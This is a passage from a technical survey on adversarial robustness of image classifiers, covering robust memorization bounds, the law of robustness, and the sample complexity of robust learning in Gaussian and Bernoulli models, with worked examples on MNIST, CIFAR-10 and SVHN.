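| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 8/255 | 0.30 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 8/255 | 0.67 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

Yang and colleagues themselves list a radius of 0.1 for MNIST, which would put the dataset at 0.27. For SVHN, they left out three of the 73,257 training images. Two of these are copies of the same image with different labels, so no robust fit exists at any radius if both are in the training set. They also removed a few duplicates and noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

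All four ratios are below 1, so robust fits of these training sets exist. Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are also this far apart in the whole population, a classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member has no robust error. Their measurements can't show that the population is separated, since unseen images may lie closer together, but the test images were no closer to training images of other classes than training images of different classes were to each other. The theorem doesn't bound how large a network must be to compute such a classifier.

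These ratios are for ℓ∞ boxes, while the earlier table is for ℓ2 balls. Switching between the two can change ρ by a factor of up to √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-10's ρ of 0.30 is about four million times too large for the regime where a robust fit needs no extra parameters, so the switch can't bring it into that regime.

The lower bound on first-layer width also holds for boxes, because a box contains the round ball of the same radius and the distances in the axis dataset are the same in both norms. At the CIFAR-10 ratio, it requires about 270 units. For boxes, Kim and colleagues also proved a stronger bound of min(n−1, d) when ρ exceeds one half. Some dataset with the same size and ρ as MNIST therefore needs 784 units in the first layer, and one matching SVHN needs 3,072.

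### The law of robustness

Robust memorization is all or nothing at a single radius. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, used a graded measure instead, the Lipschitz constant L of the whole function. This is the most that the output can change per unit of straight-line distance between inputs. They assumed that the labels contain random noise with variance σ². A network whose mean squared training error is below σ² has then fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every function in a class with p parameters that gets clearly below σ² satisfies

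$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol hides logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise the error lies. With as many parameters as examples, L is at least about √d, or 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Keeping L constant as the dimension grows takes about nd parameters.

The proof first bounds the chance that one fixed function f fits random labels, each a coin flip between +1 and −1. In high dimensions a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data, so f can't equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. At least one of these two sets has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). To fit all n examples, f would need roughly half of them to land in that set, which happens with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A class with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different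 functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least nd/L².

This bound is essentially the best possible for points spread evenly over a sphere. A function with a smooth bump of the right height on each training point fits the data while L stays constant, and storing the positions and labels takes n(d+1) numbers.

The step about smooth functions assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for any function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Gaussian clouds and uniform distributions on spheres or cubes have this property when scaled to a size of about 1. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, but photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry.

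*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption and allows any distribution in a bounded region. The factor d then disappears from the exponent, and the bound weakens to √(n/p). For CIFAR-10, this bound would permit a smooth fit with on the order of 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million. A lower bound doesn't guarantee that so few are enough, and Wu, Huang and Zhang say only that they may be. They also prove that L is at least of order n^(1/d) for a model of any size. This second bound doesn't usefully constrain L for CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is 1.004, and matters only when n is exponentially large in d.

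Comparisons with real networks can't show which of the two laws is right, mainly because nobody knows the right value of d. Images fill only a small part of pixel space, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest using an effective dimension. In a passage they call highly speculative, they assume 15 to 150 dimensions for MNIST, which gives an nd of one to ten million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to 3 million. These results agree only loosely with the prediction, which would have been 47 million if d were the actual 784 pixels.

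Wu, Huang and Zhang point out that a network with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, and they take this as support for the weaker law. But the stronger law, which multiplies n by the effective dimension, also gives a million if the effective dimension is 20. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust fit would take 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most a billion.

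L is an imperfect measure of robustness because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes L ten times larger without changing any answer. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced L with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. They proved that if a classifier fits noisy labels better than any classifier in its class could fit the population, then under isoperimetry this average distance is at most about √(p/(nd)), so large distances again take about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with network width. A large average distance is a weaker form of robustness than a correct answer throughout every ball, because many images can still be close to a boundary.

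### Robust accuracy on new examples

The bounds so far apply to fitting the training examples. Li and colleagues also found datasets for which a network's size must be exponential in d to achieve low robust error on new examples.

Their construction uses a grid over the first d−1 coordinates, with one data point per grid position and an arbitrary label for each. The last coordinate is ½ plus a tiny amount for one label and ½ minus the same amount for the other. An ordinary classifier can threshold the last coordinate at ½, and this linear rule makes no errors on unperturbed data. An adversary can erase the difference with a tiny perturbation, so a robust classifier has to encode the label of each grid position. With ten positions per coordinate and d = 11, the grid has ten billion positions. The VC dimension of networks with p parameters grows only polynomially in p, so for some choice of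 labels every network of less than exponential size in d has a robust error above a fixed constant. Points with different labels are still well separated, because they sit at different grid positions.

This result shows that capacity can limit robust generalization as well as fitting. On such datasets, a network of moderate size can fit the balls around the training examples, but no amount of data can make it robust on new examples. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than the training algorithm, explains the low robust test accuracy of real networks.

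The conjecture probably doesn't fully explain the results for photographs. With ten positions per coordinate and d = 3,072, the bound is on the order of 10^512 parameters. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, point to human vision as proof that images can be classified robustly and accurately, and the brain obviously does this with fewer parameters. The labels of photographs also don't resemble arbitrary labels on a grid. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, the required network size is exponential in k instead of d, and they cite work that compresses MNIST digits to about 10 dimensions. Network size also can't explain the 11 points that Huang and colleagues gained under attack by changing only the training method and the data.

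Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust test error. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a connection that starts from a simple inequality. Let R be the mean squared error on the unperturbed training examples. A perturbation of size ε changes the output by at most Lε, so the robust training error is at most (√R + Lε)². On new examples, no function can have an error below the noise variance σ². Therefore

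$$\text{robust generalization gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

If σ² is 0.04, Lε is 0.1 and the network fits the noisy labels exactly, the gap between robust training and test error is at least 0.03. A smooth fit to noise thus guarantees a gap, even when the network has enough parameters to satisfy the law of robustness. More and colleagues used this gap to bound L from below. For the full class of functions, they recovered the n^(1/d) bound of Wu, Huang and Zhang, and the radius did not affect its order. When they restricted the class to functions with a small robust loss, the bound did depend on the radius.

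### Whether training finds the robust fit

Discussions of capacity often merge three claims for which the evidence differs greatly: a small network can't fit the data robustly, a large one can, and training a large one will find the robust fit.

Small networks provably can't fit certain constructed datasets robustly, but this hasn't been proven for MNIST or CIFAR-10. The smallest MNIST network of 2017, which collapsed to giving every input the same answer, had roughly 12,000 parameters, more than √(nd), which is about 6,900 for MNIST. Its first layer has only two filters but produces over a thousand outputs, more than the 784 that the width bound requires. The theorems therefore don't rule out a setting of this network's parameters that fits MNIST robustly.

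The claim that large networks can fit robustly is much better supported. The constructions of Li, Kim and Egosi and their colleagues work for every dataset with ρ in the permitted range. In practice, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fitted nearly all of its attacked training images. Prach and Lampert found the same with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never move farther than their input does. This guarantees a radius around each image within which the prediction can't change, so the finding doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. The networks could also generalize well without robustness, but Prach and Lampert struggled to get robustness and generalization together.

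The weights in these constructions are chosen by hand, so the constructions do not show that training will find a robust fit. The standard training loss does not reward robustness. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) contains a theorem along these lines: when perturbed data are harder to fit than the originals, minimizing that loss favours simple features over complex robust ones, and the resulting network may have low robust accuracy.

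Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved that extreme width doesn't help if standard training continues for too long. They studied the limit of very wide networks, in which training behaves like a well-understood method called kernel regression. The task was to predict a number from noisy examples, and they measured the adversarial risk, the expected squared error after the worst perturbation of radius ε. Once the network passes through every noisy training label, this risk is at least of order

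$$\log\big(n\,\varepsilon^{d}\big),$$

which grows without limit as n increases, provided that nε^d does too.

About nε^d training points lie within the adversary's reach around a typical input, and the network reproduces the noise at each of them. The adversary can move the input to the point with the largest noise, which keeps growing with the number of points in reach. Hou and colleagues proved that if training stops at the right time, before the network has fitted the noise, its adversarial risk falls as fast as any method can achieve. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points and saw the adversarial risk fall and then rise as sharp spikes formed at the training points.

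This result doesn't transfer directly to image classifiers, because it assumes a fixed dimension and so many examples that each ball contains many of them. Even in ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, that takes far more than ten billion examples. On a real medical dataset with ten input variables, the risk levelled off at a high value instead of growing without limit. Under the proof's assumptions, no network of any size could fit all the noisy labels and stay robust, so the proof doesn't show that training misses an available robust fit. It does refute the idea that a wide enough network will be robust however it is trained.

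Hou and colleagues analysed standard training, but they also cite theoretical results on robust training of very wide networks. Gao and colleagues proved in 2019 that robust training can reach the best robust parameters within a small neighbourhood of the random starting point, given a suitable training time. However, Fu and Wang showed in 2025 that continuing robust training for too long eventually makes the network less robust.

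## The Gaussian model: robust learning needs more samples

Too little data can prevent a learner from finding a robust classifier even when a very simple one exists. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a model in which the points in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The best robust classifier in this model is linear and has only d weights, so the difficulty is unrelated to the parameter counts in the memorization bounds.

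### Two classes and three theorems

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g,$$

where g is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The classes are therefore round clouds centred at θ and −θ. (In this model θ is the centre of a class, not the parameters of a network.) The learner doesn't know θ. Its length is √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1.

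Schmidt and colleagues let the noise σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). At d = 10,000, d^(1/4) is 10, so the noise in each coordinate can be several times larger than the signal. A classifier can still do well by adding up weak evidence from thousands of coordinates.

The three theorems below use c₁, c₂ and c₃ for fixed constants.

- **Standard learning.** If σ ≤ c₁d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough. With high probability, the linear classifier with weights w = yx has a standard error of at most 1%.
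- **Robust learning, upper bound.** At similar noise levels, the linear classifier whose weights are the average of yx over n examples has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once n ≥ c₂ε²√d. This holds for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller ε, one example is enough.
- **Robust learning, lower bound.** Let σ = c₁d^(1/4) and draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian distribution. If n ≤ c₃ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

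For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as standard learning, up to a logarithmic factor. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.

### The robust error of a linear classifier

For an example labelled +1, a linear classifier's score ⟨w, x⟩ is Gaussian with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and the adversary can lower it by ε‖w‖₁. The classifier fails if the lowered score is not positive, and the same holds in mirror image for the other class. Hence

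$$\text{robust error}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1-\langle w,\theta\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Setting ε to zero gives the standard error.

When w is an average over n examples, each weight equals the right value plus noise of size σ/√n. ⟨w, θ⟩ stays close to d because the errors in different coordinates have random signs and mostly cancel. The errors don't cancel in ‖w‖₁, which sums absolute values, so they add to the adversary's push, ε‖w‖₁. If the noise dominates, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd/√n, and the push stays below the signal d only when n is larger than about 0.64ε²σ². With σ² proportional to √d, this threshold is proportional to ε²√d, which matches the upper bound.

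The same arithmetic explains the choice of d^(1/4). With one example, the ratio that determines the standard error is about √d/σ². If σ grows like d^(1/4), this ratio stays constant, so one example is enough in any dimension.

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. Schmidt and colleagues prove the upper bound, with explicit constants, only for σ up to d^(1/4)/32 and n of at least 64ε²√d. This example is much noisier than that, but the formula for the robust error still applies. The signal ⟨w, θ⟩ is about 10,000 for every n.

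| Examples n | Spread of the score, σ‖w‖₂ | Adversary's push, ε‖w‖₁ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,550 | 20,300 | 0.004% | 99.998% |
| 4 | 1,350 | 10,800 | negligible | 71% |
| 9 | 970 | 7,800 | negligible | 1.2% |
| 16 | 800 | 6,500 | negligible | 0.0006% |

After one example, the classifier makes about one mistake in 23,000 on unperturbed inputs, but the adversary can fool it on almost all of them. After nine examples, the average score exceeds the adversary's push by 2.25 standard deviations. These figures are for a typical training set, and the error under attack after nine examples varies from about 0.8% to 1.7% between training sets.

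This robust error is entirely a robust generalization gap, because the robust training error is zero in every row. With one training example, for instance, the classifier's score on that example is about 260,000, far more than the adversary can remove.

The number of examples needed for robustness grows with the dimension d, as the theorems predict. With d = 100 million, σ = 50 and the same ε, one example still gives a standard error of about 0.003%, but the averaging classifier needs about 480 examples to bring its robust error below one half, compared with 5 at d = 10,000.

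### Why no algorithm or network escapes

Averaging might simply be a bad way to learn. The lower bound covers every other way as well, and its proof is short.

The proof starts by drawing θ from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each coordinate. Some spread over possible centres is necessary, since an algorithm with the right θ built in would need no data at all. Multiplying each training input by its label gives n noisy measurements of θ. By Bayes' rule, the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ is then a Gaussian distribution with variance σ²/(σ²+n) in each coordinate, centred at

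$$z=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

With little data, z is close to the origin. For σ = 5 and n = 1, z equals the single measurement divided by 26.

Given the training data, a new example labelled +1 follows a Gaussian distribution centred at z, and one labelled −1 follows a Gaussian centred at −z. Both have variance s² = σ² + σ²/(σ²+n) in each coordinate, where the first term is the noise in the example and the second is the uncertainty about θ.

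Now suppose no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract z from every example labelled +1 and add z to every example labelled −1. This centres both clouds at the origin, where they coincide, so the input no longer carries any information about the label. Let q be the probability that the classifier labels a point from this common cloud +1. It is then wrong on a share 1 − q of the +1 examples and a share q of the −1 examples, which averages to one half.

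What remains is the probability that z is small enough. Over all draws of θ and of the training data, the coordinates of z are independent Gaussian numbers with variance n/(σ²+n), so

$$\text{expected robust error}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_i|g_i|\le\varepsilon\right].$$

The largest of d standard Gaussian variables is below 2√(2 log d) with probability at least 1 − 1/d. The bracketed condition therefore holds with at least that probability when n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d). Substituting σ = c₁d^(1/4) gives the theorem.

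The proof describes the classifier only by the region where it outputs +1, and this region can have any shape. The bound therefore holds for networks of any size and for any training method, including robust training with unlimited computation. Widening a network, which in 2017 allowed it to fit the attacked CIFAR-10 images, would not reduce the number of samples the bound requires.

The adversary doesn't need to know the classifier, because one shift per class works against every classifier. Similarly, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images made for one network often fooled another. Moving the class centres would have the same effect as shifting the examples, so, as Schmidt and colleagues point out, the bound also applies to a classifier tested on unperturbed data from a slightly shifted distribution.

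### Where the lower bound begins to bind

The bound is uninformative at the size of the worked example. The largest of 10,000 standard Gaussian numbers is typically about 4. With σ = 5 and one training example, the largest coordinate of z is therefore about 0.78, but the adversary can remove only 0.5. The probability that every coordinate is below 0.5 is around 10^(−47), so the lower bound on the robust error is practically zero.

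With σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 0.5, the bound reaches 25% only at about 100,000 dimensions for one example and about 19 million for nine. The bound also begins to bind at d = 10,000 if σ rises to about 8, but one example then gives a standard classification error of nearly 6%, so the contrast with standard learning is weaker.

The bound is this weak because it counts only the cases in which the adversary can erase z completely. If a few coordinates of z slightly exceed ε in magnitude, the classes are still nearly indistinguishable, but the bound assumes the learner can tell them apart perfectly.

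Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, filled this gap by computing the smallest possible error for every n. They pair up examples from opposite classes that the adversary can move to the same point. Any classifier must get at least one example in each pair wrong, so every pairing gives a lower bound on the error. They proved that the best pairing's bound equals the error of the best classifier.

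For two Gaussian classes with known centres, the best attack is again one fixed shift per class, and the best classifier is linear. An ℓ∞ adversary moves each coordinate of the centre towards zero by ε, or to zero if its magnitude is below ε. The optimal weights are proportional to the shifted centre. The optimal robust classifier therefore ignores every coordinate that the adversary can move to zero, even though those coordinates would help on unperturbed inputs.

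After n examples, the learner faces this same problem with centres z and −z. Let S(z) be the vector z with each coordinate moved towards zero by ε in this way. The smallest achievable robust error is then the average over z of

$$\Phi\big(-\|S(z)\|_2/s\big).$$

With d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and a Gaussian θ, this comes to about 43% for one example, 23% for two, 3% for four and less than 1% for five. (Bhagoji and colleagues' formula uses σ instead of s, which leaves out the uncertainty about θ but does not change these rounded figures.) So at this size, where the 2018 bound is uninformative, even the best possible learner needs several examples for a task whose standard version takes one.

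Averaging needs ten examples to get below 1%, twice as many as the best learner, because it keeps thousands of small, mostly noisy weights that the adversary can exploit. Bhagoji and colleagues note that their exact formula closes the logarithmic gap between the 2018 bounds, and for very large d it puts the transition at around ε²σ²/log d. The lower bound therefore had the right order of growth, and the extra logarithm in the upper bound comes from averaging.

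### How far the premises hold for images

The √d gap depends on the noise scale. Robust learning takes a number of examples proportional to ε²σ². Standard learning takes one example until σ reaches about d^(1/4), and beyond that a number proportional to σ⁴/d. The ratio is therefore largest when σ is about d^(1/4), the scale that Schmidt and colleagues chose. The gap grows with the dimension only if the noise does. Schmidt and colleagues concede that σ could be much smaller for real images, which would make robust classification easier.

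Distances between training images can't show whether robust learning needs more samples. Bhagoji and colleagues applied their pairing method to 2,000 images from each of two classes, using MNIST and similar datasets, and found that ℓ∞ perturbations forced almost no errors until the radius reached 0.5. But samples from the Gaussian model would also show almost no forced errors. In the worked example, two inputs with different labels typically differ by about 28 in at least one coordinate, and the adversary can close a distance of only 1 by moving both. The robustness ratio ρ used in the memorization bounds is therefore about 0.04 for a small training set, so a robust fit is easy and the difficulty appears only on new examples.

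A second premise is that the learner knows nothing about θ in advance. The lower bound is an average over random centres, so it applies only to algorithms that have to work for most centres. An image classifier only has to work for images, and convolutional layers already build in some knowledge of them. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more knowledge could make robust classifiers easier to learn. The bound also covers only labelled examples, and in this model unlabelled examples can supply most of the missing information.

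Training on related tasks doesn't necessarily close the gap. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied simplified transformers trained on many Gaussian tasks, each with a new random orientation. The transformer must then classify a perturbed input from an unseen task, using labelled examples in its prompt and no further training. Getting within a fixed distance of the best possible error takes one example for standard prediction, but a number proportional to √d for robust prediction. Robust training on the earlier tasks gives the transformer a general method for robust classification, but locating the classes of the new task still requires examples from that task.

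The choice of norm matters because it determines how far the adversary can move an input. In 10,000 dimensions, the corners of an ℓ∞ box of radius 0.5 are at a straight-line distance of 50 from its centre. If the adversary could move an input by a straight-line distance of only 0.5, the error of the one-example classifier would rise from 0.004% to 0.007%. With a straight-line limit of ε√d, the adversary can reach every point of the ℓ∞ box and more, so the 2018 lower bound applies unchanged. Kumano's adversary has a limit of this size.

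An ℓ∞ adversary also does the most damage when the signal is spread thinly over many coordinates. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) compares two centres of length 6, with σ = 1 and ε = 6/√d. One has all its length in a single coordinate, and the other has 6/√d in every coordinate. Without an adversary, the best classifier's error is about one in a billion for both. The adversary barely affects the concentrated centre when d is large, but it can move the spread-out one exactly to the origin, so every classifier has a robust error of at least one half. The need for extra samples also depends on the kind of noise, and in a model with binary coordinates a simple rounding step removes it.

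The lower bound guarantees an error of one half, while attacks on standard-trained networks often succeed on nearly every image. A bound on average error can't guarantee more than one half for two equally likely classes, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is right about one class whatever the adversary does. The bound therefore doesn't explain errors close to 100%, such as the 99.998% error of the one-example averaging classifier. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether a classifier that is accurate on unperturbed inputs must fail on almost all perturbed ones when data is scarce.

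### Unknown covariance and wider gaps

The 2018 theorems assume round clouds, and the lower bound also assumes a Gaussian prior on θ. Dan and colleagues removed both assumptions and allowed any norm. They measure difficulty by an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, R. To compute it, one moves the class centre as close to the origin as the adversary can, measures the remaining distance in units of the noise, and doubles it. The best possible robust error is Φ(−R/2). They proved that the excess over this best error, for the best algorithm and the least favourable problem with a given R, is of order

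$$e^{-R^2/8}\cdot\frac{d}{n},$$

up to smaller factors that depend on R.

The lower bound uses the fact that a classifier's robust error for the centre θ is at least its standard error for any other centre within the adversary's reach. Robust learning is therefore at least as hard as standard learning with the classes moved closer together.

For the upper bound, Dan and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that estimates the centre and covariance, subtracts the adversary's best shift, and sets the weights from the remainder. Plain averaging can miss the optimum even with unlimited data, because it converges to the best standard classifier, which may differ from the best robust one. In their 50-dimensional simulation, the robust error of averaging levelled off above the optimum, while their algorithm's error kept approaching it. In the worked example, the best standard and robust classifiers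 are the same because the adversary shrinks all coordinates of θ by the same amount.

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether the gap between standard and robust learning could be wider than √d when a good robust classifier exists. Dan and colleagues compared their rate for robust learning with the standard rate and found that the ratio ranges from constant to exponential in d, depending on the perturbation radius and the distance between the classes.

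The exponential ratios compare two tiny errors, so they don't mean that a useful level of robustness takes exponentially more data. In the worked example, R is 20 and the corresponding standard ratio is 40. At equal n, the robust excess error is about e^150, or 10^65, times the standard excess error, but it is still only around e^(−50)·d/n, which is far too small to matter. These rates also describe very large training sets. The algorithm inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which takes at least d examples, whereas the worked example needed only nine for a robust error near 1%.

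*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) addresses the question more directly, using data on which some linear classifier has no robust error, so the best standard and robust errors are both zero. For every learning algorithm, there is such a distribution on which its expected robust error is at least of order d/n. On the same distribution, the maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from both classes, has an expected standard error of order 1/n. Robust learning therefore needs about d times as many examples to reach a given error, for both ℓ∞ and straight-line distance.

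The gap arises because, for these distributions, only one flat boundary separates the perturbation balls around the two classes. To find it, a learner needs examples from the very edges of the classes, and the number it needs grows with d. Many boundaries separate the unperturbed points, and a learner can find one without seeing those edges.

The factor of d disappears when there is a fixed gap between the boundary and the balls around the two classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, trained on attacked examples then reaches a robust error of order 1/n. The constant depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the data, but not on d. The image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured do have a gap, with every ρ below 1. However, the guarantee applies to linear boundaries, and linear classifiers do poorly on photographs.

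The gap can be even wider if the data may follow any distribution and the classifier comes from an arbitrary fixed class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the ratio can then be arbitrarily large or even infinite for learners that minimize the robust error on their training set.

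## Binary data and the training-set experiments of 2018

The 2018 work on sample complexity started from a contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on both datasets with PGD and tracked the robust error on training and test images. On MNIST the two errors stayed close, and the network classified about 90% of attacked test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10 a wide ResNet again fitted nearly all of its attacked training images, as in 2017, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 points less. It still generalized well to unattacked images, with a standard test accuracy of about 87%.

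In the Gaussian model, robust learning takes about √d times as many examples as standard learning. This could explain the results on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, because the two training sets are similar in size and the usual perturbation radius is ten times as large on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the data that could remove the need for extra examples, and identified MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels as a candidate.

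### The Bernoulli model

In their second model every input coordinate is +1 or −1. A hidden vector θ, also made of +1s and −1s, represents one class, and −θ represents the other. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each coordinate of the input is drawn independently:

$$x_i=\begin{cases} y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12+\tau\\ -y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12-\tau\end{cases}$$

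An input is therefore a noisy copy of θ or −θ. Classification gets harder as τ decreases from ½, where there is no noise, to 0, where the input carries no information about the label.

Schmidt and colleagues chose τ so that standard learning is as easy as in the Gaussian model. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), the linear classifier with weights w = yx, built from one training example, has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. The worked example of the Gaussian model, with d = 10,000 and σ = 5, corresponds to τ = 0.1, so each coordinate agrees with its class 60% of the time. One training example then gives a standard error of about 0.003%.

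This classifier's average score on a new example is about 400. An adversary of radius ε can lower the score by 10,000ε, so a radius of 0.04 is enough to cancel that average. More training examples help, as they do in the Gaussian model. At a radius of 0.1, half the average signal per coordinate, a classifier that averages its training examples fails on nearly every attacked input after training on one example, on about half after four, and on about 1.3% after nine.

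Schmidt and colleagues proved that every linear classifier has this problem. The n examples provide only n noisy signs for each coordinate of θ, so the coordinate's expected value given the data is at most of order τ√n. Whatever weights w the learner uses, the average score on a new example is then at most of order τ²√n·‖w‖₁, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁. The learner therefore needs n to be at least about ε²/τ⁴, which equals ε²d when τ = d^(−1/4). If ε is of the same order as τ, this is about √d examples, as in the Gaussian model. The proven constants are weak. With ε = τ = d^(−1/4), the theorem rules out a robust error below 25% from a single example only once d reaches about 7 trillion.

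Beyond a radius of 3τ, extra data doesn't help, because every linear classifier then has a robust error of at least one sixth.

A slightly non-linear classifier avoids this by first rounding each coordinate to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. Suppose the single training example is the first row of the table, with label +1, so its coordinates become the weights. A new example of the same class differs from it in the third coordinate, and the adversary may change each coordinate by 0.7.

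| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | |
| New example | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| After the attack | +0.3 | −0.3 | −1.7 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| After rounding | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |

The attack lowers the linear classifier's score from 3 to −0.5, which changes its answer. Rounding restores the original input exactly, because the adversary must move a coordinate by at least 1 to make it cross zero. The robust error at any radius below 1 therefore equals the standard error, and one training example is enough for both. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, this shared error is about 0.003%, even at radii several times larger than any linear classifier can withstand.

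Rounding can't remove the need for extra data in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound also covers non-linear classifiers. Gaussian coordinates can fall near zero, and with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, about 8% of them are close enough for the adversary to flip their sign. The Gaussian and binary models are equally easy for standard learning, but the number of samples they need for robust learning differs by a factor of about √d. How easy a dataset is to classify normally therefore doesn't predict how much extra data robust learning will need.

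Robust training usually gives a higher error on unperturbed test inputs than standard training does. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more training data can increase this difference in both the Gaussian and the Bernoulli model, at least over some range of sample sizes.

### Thresholds in robust MNIST networks

Robust training on MNIST can produce something close to rounding without it being built into the network. Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their robust networks and found that only 3 of the 32 filters were in use. Each had a single non-zero weight, so it didn't combine neighbouring pixels. It computed ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x, with constants α and β, which is zero up to a threshold and rises from there. If a pixel starts far enough below the threshold, the adversary can't change the filter's output by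 perturbing it. The standard-trained network had no such filters.

Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that thresholding explains many of the successful defences on MNIST. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because when Mądry and colleagues built thresholding features into a network by hand, without robust training, PGD fooled the network on every test image.

Thresholds also protect only against an adversary that is limited in how much it can change each pixel. An adversary limited only in the total change can concentrate it on a few pixels and push them across the threshold. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that MNIST was "far from being solved", because every existing network could be fooled by perturbations that were small or made no sense to a human.

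Thresholds like those in the 2017 network can also hide the gradient that PGD follows. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks learned the same kind of thresholding filter. It withstood gradient-based attacks but did poorly against decision-based ones, which use only the network's predicted class. However, the number of such filters didn't reliably predict whether a network would have this weakness.

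### Training on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

To see whether robustness on real images also requires more data, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes. Each subset had equal shares of every class and contained all the smaller subsets. They trained with 20 steps of PGD on MNIST and 10 on the other two datasets, and tested every network with 20 steps.

For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best accuracy over all the training radii and network sizes they tried, because they wanted to measure a property of the dataset rather than of one network. Standard training usually gave the best standard accuracy, and training at the largest radius gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test radius.

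On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took significantly more training images with an attack than without one. Part of this result holds by definition, because robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy. Only the size of the difference is an empirical finding. The experiments don't test whether this difference grows like √d.

SVHN provides better evidence because it is large enough for the accuracy curves to flatten. Standard accuracy reached its maximum with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy did, so over a range of training-set sizes, extra images improved only robust accuracy. This result doesn't follow from the definitions of standard and robust accuracy, because each curve is compared with its own maximum.

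The CIFAR-10 curves are harder to interpret. No method at the time exceeded 50% robust accuracy, even against a mild adversary, and 50,000 images were too few to show where either curve would level off. The CIFAR-10 subset experiments also used a ResNet of ordinary width, the kind that had failed to fit attacked images in 2017, so limited capacity as well as limited data may have held back robust accuracy.

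### A built-in threshold on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The Bernoulli model makes a prediction that one can test: on nearly binary data, a network with built-in thresholds should need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with two fixed channels,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-(1-\varepsilon)\big),$$

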